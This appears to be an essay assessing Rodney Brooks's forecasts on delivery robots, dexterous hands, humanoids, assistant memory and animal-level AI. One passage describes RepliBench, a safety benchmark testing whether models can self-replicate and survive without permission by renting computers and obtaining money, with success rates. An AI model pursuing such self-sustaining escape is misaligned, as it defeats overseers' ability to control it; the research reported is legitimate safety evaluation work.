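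In 2025 the Swiss company RIVR and the parcel carrier Veho began a small trial in Austin, Texas, of a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. It carried parcels from a van to customers' doors and could climb steps. The trial started with one robot, accompanied by a person. This is much closer to Brooks's milestone than he implied when he said that nothing "at all" had been demonstrated.

None of these robots put a parcel inside the front door, so both dates hold as originally worded. But Brooks doesn't always apply that condition. In January 2026 he described a task that a nine-year-old could do, which was to climb out of a van, go up an unfamiliar staircase and leave a package on the ground or in a drop bin. The Austin robot did much of that easier task, although it could not have opened an unfamiliar bin.

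### Were the early grades safe?

Brooks graded both 2028 claims about 18 months early because eight of the ten years he had allowed had passed and he saw no real progress. That is weak evidence by itself, because a technology can improve quickly after years of disappointment, as Waymo's driverless taxis did.

A better argument for his view is that hardware takes time to develop. A company that wanted to deploy a care robot by the end of 2027 would need a reliable prototype now, and would then have to test it on vulnerable people, satisfy regulators and set up manufacturing. The elder-care grade is therefore very safe. The parcel grade is a little less safe, because several companies are working on the problem and a doorstep robot doesn't need to touch anyone. A delivery company could plausibly put such robots into regular use in 2027. Brooks would still be right if they stopped at the door,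 but he might have to insist that the robot go inside, a condition he has sometimes ignored.

### Dexterous hands

How to judge Brooks's prediction about dexterous hands (NET 2030, BY 2040) depends on what he meant by "generally available". If he meant only that they would be on sale, the first date was wrong when he wrote it, because Shadow Robot, a London company, had been selling a five-fingered hand for more than a decade. Cheaper hands have followed, including the LEAP Hand, a 2023 design from Carnegie Mellon University that researchers can build for about $2,000.

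His comment in the table makes clear that he meant wide use. He wrote that, despite impressive lab demos, the hands on widely used robots had not improved in 40 years. Most industrial robots still have a parallel-jaw gripper, a mid-1960s design with two fingers that move together and apart. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

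DeGeurin (2026), in *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’*, describes a detached robot hand that can type on a keyboard and play a video game. This is more evidence of dexterity in the lab, but Brooks's prediction is about hands that many people can use.

Suction grippers have improved much more, and Brooks says they are now far better than jointed hands at picking objects from a jumbled pile. A soft suction cup changes shape to fit whatever it touches and allows the object to twist or rock slightly, so the robot doesn't need to control the contact precisely. Companies have also adapted their packaging, choosing plastic bags that won't tear when a cup pulls on them. Brooks concludes that the next advances may come from special-purpose grippers for fruit, clothing or small parts.

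### Why he expects slow progress

Companies building humanoid robots hope to repeat deep learning's success in speech, images and text by training robots on huge numbers of examples. Two of them, Tesla and Figure, rely on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks argues that they are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record what the hands feel.

He begins with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. This shows that fingertip touch matters, but also that she could light a match without it. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what someone could do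 with vision alone.

Brooks also points out that engineers processed raw signals before feeding them into the successful learning systems. Speech programs typically cut sound into short frames and separate its frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image programs used a network structure modeled on the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models split text into common words and word fragments. People had long known how to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record and replay touch, so nobody knows how to prepare touch data for a learning system.

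This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but the history is more mixed than he suggests. Since 2020, image programs based on transformers have matched or beaten the older design with much less built-in knowledge of vision, provided they had enough training data. Preparing the data better helps, but using more data can sometimes replace that preparation.

Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They typically learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current sensor readings. He suspects that people instead follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

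Both complaints rest on a distinction Brooks first drew in 1991. A *situated* robot responds to its surroundings as things happen. An *embodied* robot has a body whose actions affect the world and immediately change what it senses. A robot face that holds a conversation is situated but hardly embodied, since it exchanges no forces with anything. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied, but it is not situated if it senses only its own motion. A care robot has to be both. In what he calls the most important sentence of his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks says that current training ignores or tries to cancel out a robot's weight and forces, which reduces the robot to one of many "apps with legs and arms".

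### The case against him

One reader of the 2025 essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she still couldn't reach into a bag and find the right object without looking, which many factory jobs require. Another reader pointed out that skeptics had once said a program could never master language without experience of the things that words refer to. Brooks concedes in the essay that large language models surprised nearly everyone on this point, himself included. The second reader added that there is no internet-sized collection of data about dexterity.

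Companies have since begun to build one. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist said it had collected 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That month Physical Intelligence reported that a newer model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours in a day and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Physical Intelligence published the most direct reply in December 2025. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, had listed 15 tasks that an eight-year-old can do but robots couldn't, and Brooks had used them as evidence in his essay. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on several of these tasks, including opening a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and they succeeded about half the time overall. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch.

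These results make it hard to argue that robots need a sense of touch to do useful manual work. They are weaker evidence against his prediction about dexterous hands, because the robots didn't have such hands, and they fit his view that simpler grippers may be the better investment. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most jobs.

Some companies seem to agree with him about touch. A month after his essay, Figure announced a robot with fingertip sensors that could detect a force of three grams. This supports his view about touch but weakens his forecast, which assumes that the industry will keep collecting the wrong data.

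Brooks has been inconsistent about how certain he is. In 2025 he told a reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." In November 2026 he took a more defensible position in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), saying that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had success after success and that nobody knows how far they can go.

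Katja Grace and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The median estimate was that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee in a little under six years, or by about 2022. In late 2025, robots were still slower than a store employee. Brooks made no prediction about laundry, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests his dates for physical robots were cautious for the time.

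### Humanoids and the forecast for 2036

Brooks has since predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism.

Humanoid robots are dangerous because of how they balance. People's legs are springy and store energy in the tendons, but most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors that correct a stumble with a burst of energy. If the robot falls anyway, that energy goes into fast-moving metal limbs. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy, and he advises people to stay three meters away from a full-sized one. His energy figure may be too low, because a robot twice as tall also falls twice as far, so the fall itself releases about 16 times as much energy.

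Lighter robots are less dangerous, but Brooks points out that they can't carry much or support an elderly person, which removes one of the main reasons for building humanoids. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics said the company had a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely work beside people in industry, and called that timeline conservative. Brooks replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not." The 24 months would end in about September 2027, making the plan an early test of his safety forecast.

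Brooks expects plenty of humanoids by about 2040, but says they will look very different. Many will have wheels, and some will have three arms, simple grippers or suction cups, but companies will still call them humanoids. This seems plausible, and it contrasts with the prediction of a humanoid company chief executive he cites, who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. Such broad use of the word will also make the 2036 forecast harder to grade, since people may disagree about which machines count.

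The word "pathetic" also makes Brooks's prediction hard to test, because he says that dexterity could improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic, and he names no task that would prove him wrong. Holson's list would be a reasonable test if Brooks set a required success rate and speed in advance.

The forecast also conflicts with his 2018 deadline for dexterous hands, BY 2040. If the hands in use are still pathetic at the start of 2036, they will have five years to become good and generally available. He says hardware usually takes decades to spread, so he should now expect to miss the deadline. It is the only one of the eight dates that slow progress can prove wrong.

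## Predictions about conversation, memory and animal-like minds

The last four rows of the AI table cover a talking assistant and machines with something like the mind of a mouse, a dog and a six-year-old child. Brooks has graded only the prediction about the assistant. He decided he had been too optimistic, and on his original wording he was probably right.

### An assistant that remembers

Brooks predicted a conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a lab demo no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025.

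In January 2023 Brooks saw neither ability. Nobody seemed to have connected ChatGPT or its relatives to speech, and the text versions didn't understand their history with a particular person. A year later he judged half of the prediction fulfilled, because ChatGPT could now talk and listen without falling into patterns, but its only memory was its "token buffer", the text of the current conversation. He reprinted that comment in January 2025 without adding to it. In January 2026 he conceded the 2025 date, saying that a language model would need "some form of episodic memory" outside the buffer, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

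By then millions of people were using assistants with a memory outside the buffer. OpenAI began testing one in ChatGPT in February 2024, a month after Brooks pointed out that such a memory was missing. The model writes short notes about the user, and the software adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on the user's past conversations, including details that nobody asked it to save. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained similar features that year. Claude can search old conversations and copy relevant passages into the current one. None of these methods changes the neural network.

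ChatGPT's voice mode has used its memory since September 2024. In 2025 Amazon began offering Alexa+ on its Echo speakers, which Brooks had named as a ready-made platform. Alexa+ remembers what people tell it about themselves.

Early versions forgot a lot. *LongMemEval* (Di Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested assistants with 500 questions about long chat histories. To answer them, an assistant had to combine facts from several sessions, notice when a fact had changed, or say that the user had never mentioned it. Commercial assistants and models with large buffers lost about 30% of their accuracy when the information was spread over many sessions. Memory software then improved quickly, and a system called Hindsight scored 91.4% on the same test in December 2025. The questions have definite answers, though, so an assistant could answer them correctly and still be tiresome to talk to.

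Whether Brooks was wrong depends on the standard used to judge him. In January 2026 he wanted an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". Nothing deployed in 2025 clearly did that, but his 2018 prediction doesn't mention this requirement. His earlier remarks suggest a more modest standard. In his July 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he contrasted the Echo with a four-year-old, who can keep track of many minutes of conversation. In a podcast interview transcribed by transcript.lol, apparently the one he gave Lex Fridman in 2021, he complained about assistants that "You can't refer to what we talked about yesterday." By the end of 2025 people could do that with all the main assistants, though not always reliably.

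Brooks credited himself with the shakier half of the prediction. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Regular users also learn to spot a model's favorite phrases. Still, Brooks wrote "easily", and he was comparing these agents with smart speakers that answered in stock sentences.

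Brooks's date of 2025 was about right by the 2018 wording, and he probably marked himself wrong on a prediction that came true. His date for the lab demo is easier to dispute. In July 2021 Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a research chatbot that stored facts about the people it talked to and used them in later sessions. If that counts as long-term context, the demo came before 2023 and Brooks was too pessimistic. He could answer that BlenderBot's conversation was too limited to meet his second condition.

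### The level of a mouse

Brooks next predicted that an AI system "with an ongoing existence", at the level of a mouse, would arrive no earlier than 2030. He explained that no day would repeat another for such a system, whereas every day was a repeat for the AI systems of 2018. He added that he would need a whole new blog post to explain the idea. He doesn't seem to have written it, and the comment was still in his table in January 2026.

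In his July 2018 essay, Brooks complained that AI systems were "transactional programs that people run when they want something". When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, engineers had to find it computers, feed it the moves and restart it when necessary. Brooks recalled an account in which AlphaGo needed 200 engineers, while Lee needed a cup of coffee. For Brooks, a system with an ongoing existence would look after its own needs, understand the world it lives in and keep itself going. That world could be the cloud, so the system wouldn't need a body. He thought that a Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, already did a little of this, because it finds its charger when its battery is low and signals for help when it gets stuck.

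Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported Brooks as saying that machines would only be as smart as a mouse by 2029. Taken literally, that would contradict the date in his own predictions. He was responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level machines by then, so he more likely meant that machines would be no smarter than a mouse.

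Some AI systems now meet the definition in brackets. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, runs continuously on its owner's computer, checks for tasks at intervals and keeps its memories in text files, so its days differ from one another. But it doesn't look after itself, because its owner pays for the electricity and the model.

Safety researchers have tested whether models could sustain themselves, an ability they consider dangerous. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models tasks an AI would need to master to copy itself and survive without permission, such as renting computers and obtaining money. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have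 become far more capable since. If no self-sustaining AI appears before 2030, one reason may be that developers are trying to prevent it, which isn't the difficulty Brooks had in mind.

Mice still learn from experience better than AI systems do. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues put mice in an unfamiliar branching maze with water at one of its 64 dead ends. The mice learned the way after about ten drinks. An AI agent could write the route down, but notes are a poor way to store a skill, and further training on new material tends to damage what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Google researchers have designed networks that keep changing part of themselves as they read, but the main assistants still seem to depend on notes and searches.

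Brooks predicted that AI would reach the level of a mouse first, then a dog, then a child. AI has not developed in that order, and models that can prove theorems still can't do some of what a mouse does. This makes "at the level of a mouse" very hard to judge. Many people would accept a program that ran for months, paid for its own computing and learned from its mistakes, and one could plausibly appear within the three years left. To dispute that it qualified, Brooks would have to write the missing blog post explaining what he meant.

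### As faithful as a dog

Brooks gave 2048 as the earliest year for a robot that "seems as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog". He commented that many people thought such robots already existed, and that these people were quite wrong. Hiltzik (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist, quoted the 2018 comment as if Brooks had just written it, but Brooks has added nothing since 2018.

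Because the prediction says "seems", a robot doesn't have to be faithful if people who know dogs feel that it is. Brooks has described how little that can take. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, also from July 2018, he recalled Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s. Kismet made eye contact, followed movement and reacted to tone of voice, but it understood no English and spoke nonsense. A volunteer who didn't know this took turns talking with it and showed it his watch. When he leaned in and Kismet drew back, he asked, "Am I too close?"

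In the same essay Brooks discussed a 2015 study by Miho Nagasawa and colleagues, who found that eye contact raises both dogs' and their owners' levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Each then looks at the other more, which raises the levels further. Brooks thought that robots "could certainly be made to hijack that same pathway", at least on the human side. He also offered what he called a wacky thought, that people may bond with dogs partly by exchanging bacteria, which a robot couldn't do. If the bacteria don't matter, his argument suggests that a robot could seem attentive long before 2048.

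For some people, robots have come close on faithfulness too. Marian Banks and colleagues, in *Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes* (2008), gave residents regular visits from either a real dog or Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had no visits, with no significant difference between the two, and both grew attached to the dog or robot that visited them. But weekly visits are a weak test of faithfulness, and an owner who lived with Aibo would soon find its limits.

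Intelligence is harder to compare. Chaser, a border collie, learned the names of 1,022 toys, and any robot connected to a language model has a larger vocabulary. But Chaser could also run across rough ground, find the right toy in a pile and bring it back, and a robot that failed at such things would soon seem less clever than a dog.

Brooks never said how he would decide whether this prediction had come true. But in the first of his July 2018 essays quoted above, he wrote that informed people should judge an AI with the abilities of children after spending a long time with both it and real children. By the same standard, dog owners could judge the robot after living with it for six months. Researchers could add the attachment test that József Topál and colleagues adapted for dogs in 1998, in which the owner and a stranger take turns leaving the room while observers watch whom the dog follows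 and greets. A robot programmed to pass would still count, because the prediction is about how the robot seems.

Of the dates still open in these rows, this one is the most likely to prove too pessimistic. Conversation, memory and four-legged walking have all improved greatly since 2018, and 21 years remain.

### What a six-year-old understands

In the last row, Brooks predicted that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea about its own existence", or about the existence of humans "in the way that a six year old understands humans". Because he wrote "or", a robot with either kind of understanding by then would prove him wrong.

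Brooks describes the false-belief task, which psychologists often use to test children's understanding of other people. A child watches someone learn that a toy elephant is in box A. The person leaves the room, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B. The experimenter then asks the child where the person will look on returning. Most children get this right by about age five.

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Michal Kosinski, 2024) tested language models on 40 written tasks about recognizing a person's false belief. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly in eight versions of the story, including some in which the person's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

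Other results were less favorable. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of moldy Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o nearly always recognized that the character in such stories was unaware of the problem, but it did no better than guessing when asked what the character would do next, such as pay or complain. A later OpenAI model that reasoned before answering did much better.

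These results alone can't settle the prediction, because Brooks wrote "robot". A language model in a machine with a loudspeaker would technically qualify, but a six-year-old uses this understanding while sharing a room with people. Brooks's examples of social understanding include pointing to things and saying "over there" to someone who needs help. A robot would have to work out from a person's movements that they were looking in the wrong cupboard, and tell them in time to help. A fair test would stage the elephant experiment with real people and boxes, and vary it without warning. The results from written tests suggest that reasoning is no longer the main obstacle, which makes a date after 2050 look doubtful.

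The part about the robot's own existence is almost impossible to grade. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude's network and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best version detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That might count as Claude having some idea of itself, but Brooks wrote "any real idea". He also says that nobody understands consciousness at all, so it isn't clear how anyone would recognize a real one.

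### "Point solutions" and the other 99%

Below the table, Brooks made the broader claim that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put AI at less than 1% of the way to human-level ability, a made-up figure that he thought might be ten times too high. He saw no real ideas about how to reach 5%.

This was a fair description of AI in 2018, when one program played Go, another labelled photographs and a third translated. By 2023 a single language model could translate, write essays, answer legal questions and program. Today's public models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option within given limits. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture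 is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Brooks's "long, long time" lasted about five years for work done on a computer, but his claim still holds for physical work.

Brooks made the same mistake in more detail in July 2018, when he wrote that AI able to read, debug and write computer code was "not even in the same galaxy". To demonstrate, he took a short routine that reverses a list, replaced its meaningful names with single letters and sent it to two colleagues. One ran the code and guessed part of what it did, and the other worked it out on paper. Brooks was sure that no AI could understand even the version with the original names, because if one could, every programmer would already be using it. Use by programmers was a good test. GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as people type, appeared in 2021, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

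In the same essay, Brooks was "supremely confident" that more than 50 years would pass before an AI program could meet the requirements for an MIT degree. That prediction runs until 2068, but models that can prove major conjectures should be able to pass the written courses. The laboratory classes would be harder, as would the swimming test, which Brooks mentioned as a joke.

Nobody can check the 1% figure because there is no agreed way to measure the distance. If it was roughly right for intellectual ability, the field has made a great deal of progress in under nine years, so the low figure did not indicate how long the rest would take.

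### Performance and competence

Brooks's main reply to claims of rapid progress is in his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. When a person does something well, others can guess what else that person can do. Brooks argued that people wrongly make the same guess about machines, and so mistake performance on one task for general competence. For example, someone who can say that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say whether a three-month-old could play or whether a Frisbee is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could only label images.

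Current assistants answer all of his Frisbee questions easily, so the example no longer works. In January 2025 Brooks offered a newer version of the argument. He wrote that language models look clever because they are often "essentially looking up the question in the weights" and merging answers that people had already written. This doesn't explain their recent mathematics, which includes a proof that a model could not have looked up. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

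The distinction is still useful, and the best recent evidence for it comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

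Brooks is right that test scores can mislead, but Epoch's results don't support the idea that AI systems are "point solutions". A model that does fairly well at many kinds of professional work is general, even if it is unreliable. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

His argument also makes it hard to prove him wrong, since he can call any success performance rather than competence. Brooks rejected formal tests of competence because researchers would learn to game them, and said he was content to let the market choose the best systems. The market has fairly clearly chosen AI, given how many people now use it. But wide use doesn't show that people can trust the output. Brooks warned in January 2023 that users couldn't know in advance whether an answer would be brilliant or foolish, and they still have to check.

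### Human-level AI in 2200

Brooks did give a date for human-level AI, though not in his table. For *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked each person for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined and 18 answered. Most wanted their guesses kept anonymous, but Kurzweil and Brooks were named as giving the earliest and latest dates, 2029 and 2200. Both dates appear in the chapter as reproduced by the publisher, Packt. Brooks also confirmed them, and wrote afterwards that he wished he had said 2300 and was using that year in his talks.

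He also admitted that he might have skewed the average, which was 2099. Without him it would have been about 2093.

Brooks's answer is unusual for him because the question attached a probability to the date, which he never does in his tables. He gave human-level AI at least even odds of arriving by 2200. A long wait is still possible if "human-level" includes everything a person can do with their hands. But 2200 is 174 years away, about two and a half times as long as the field has existed, and most of the progress on intellectual tasks has come since he answered.
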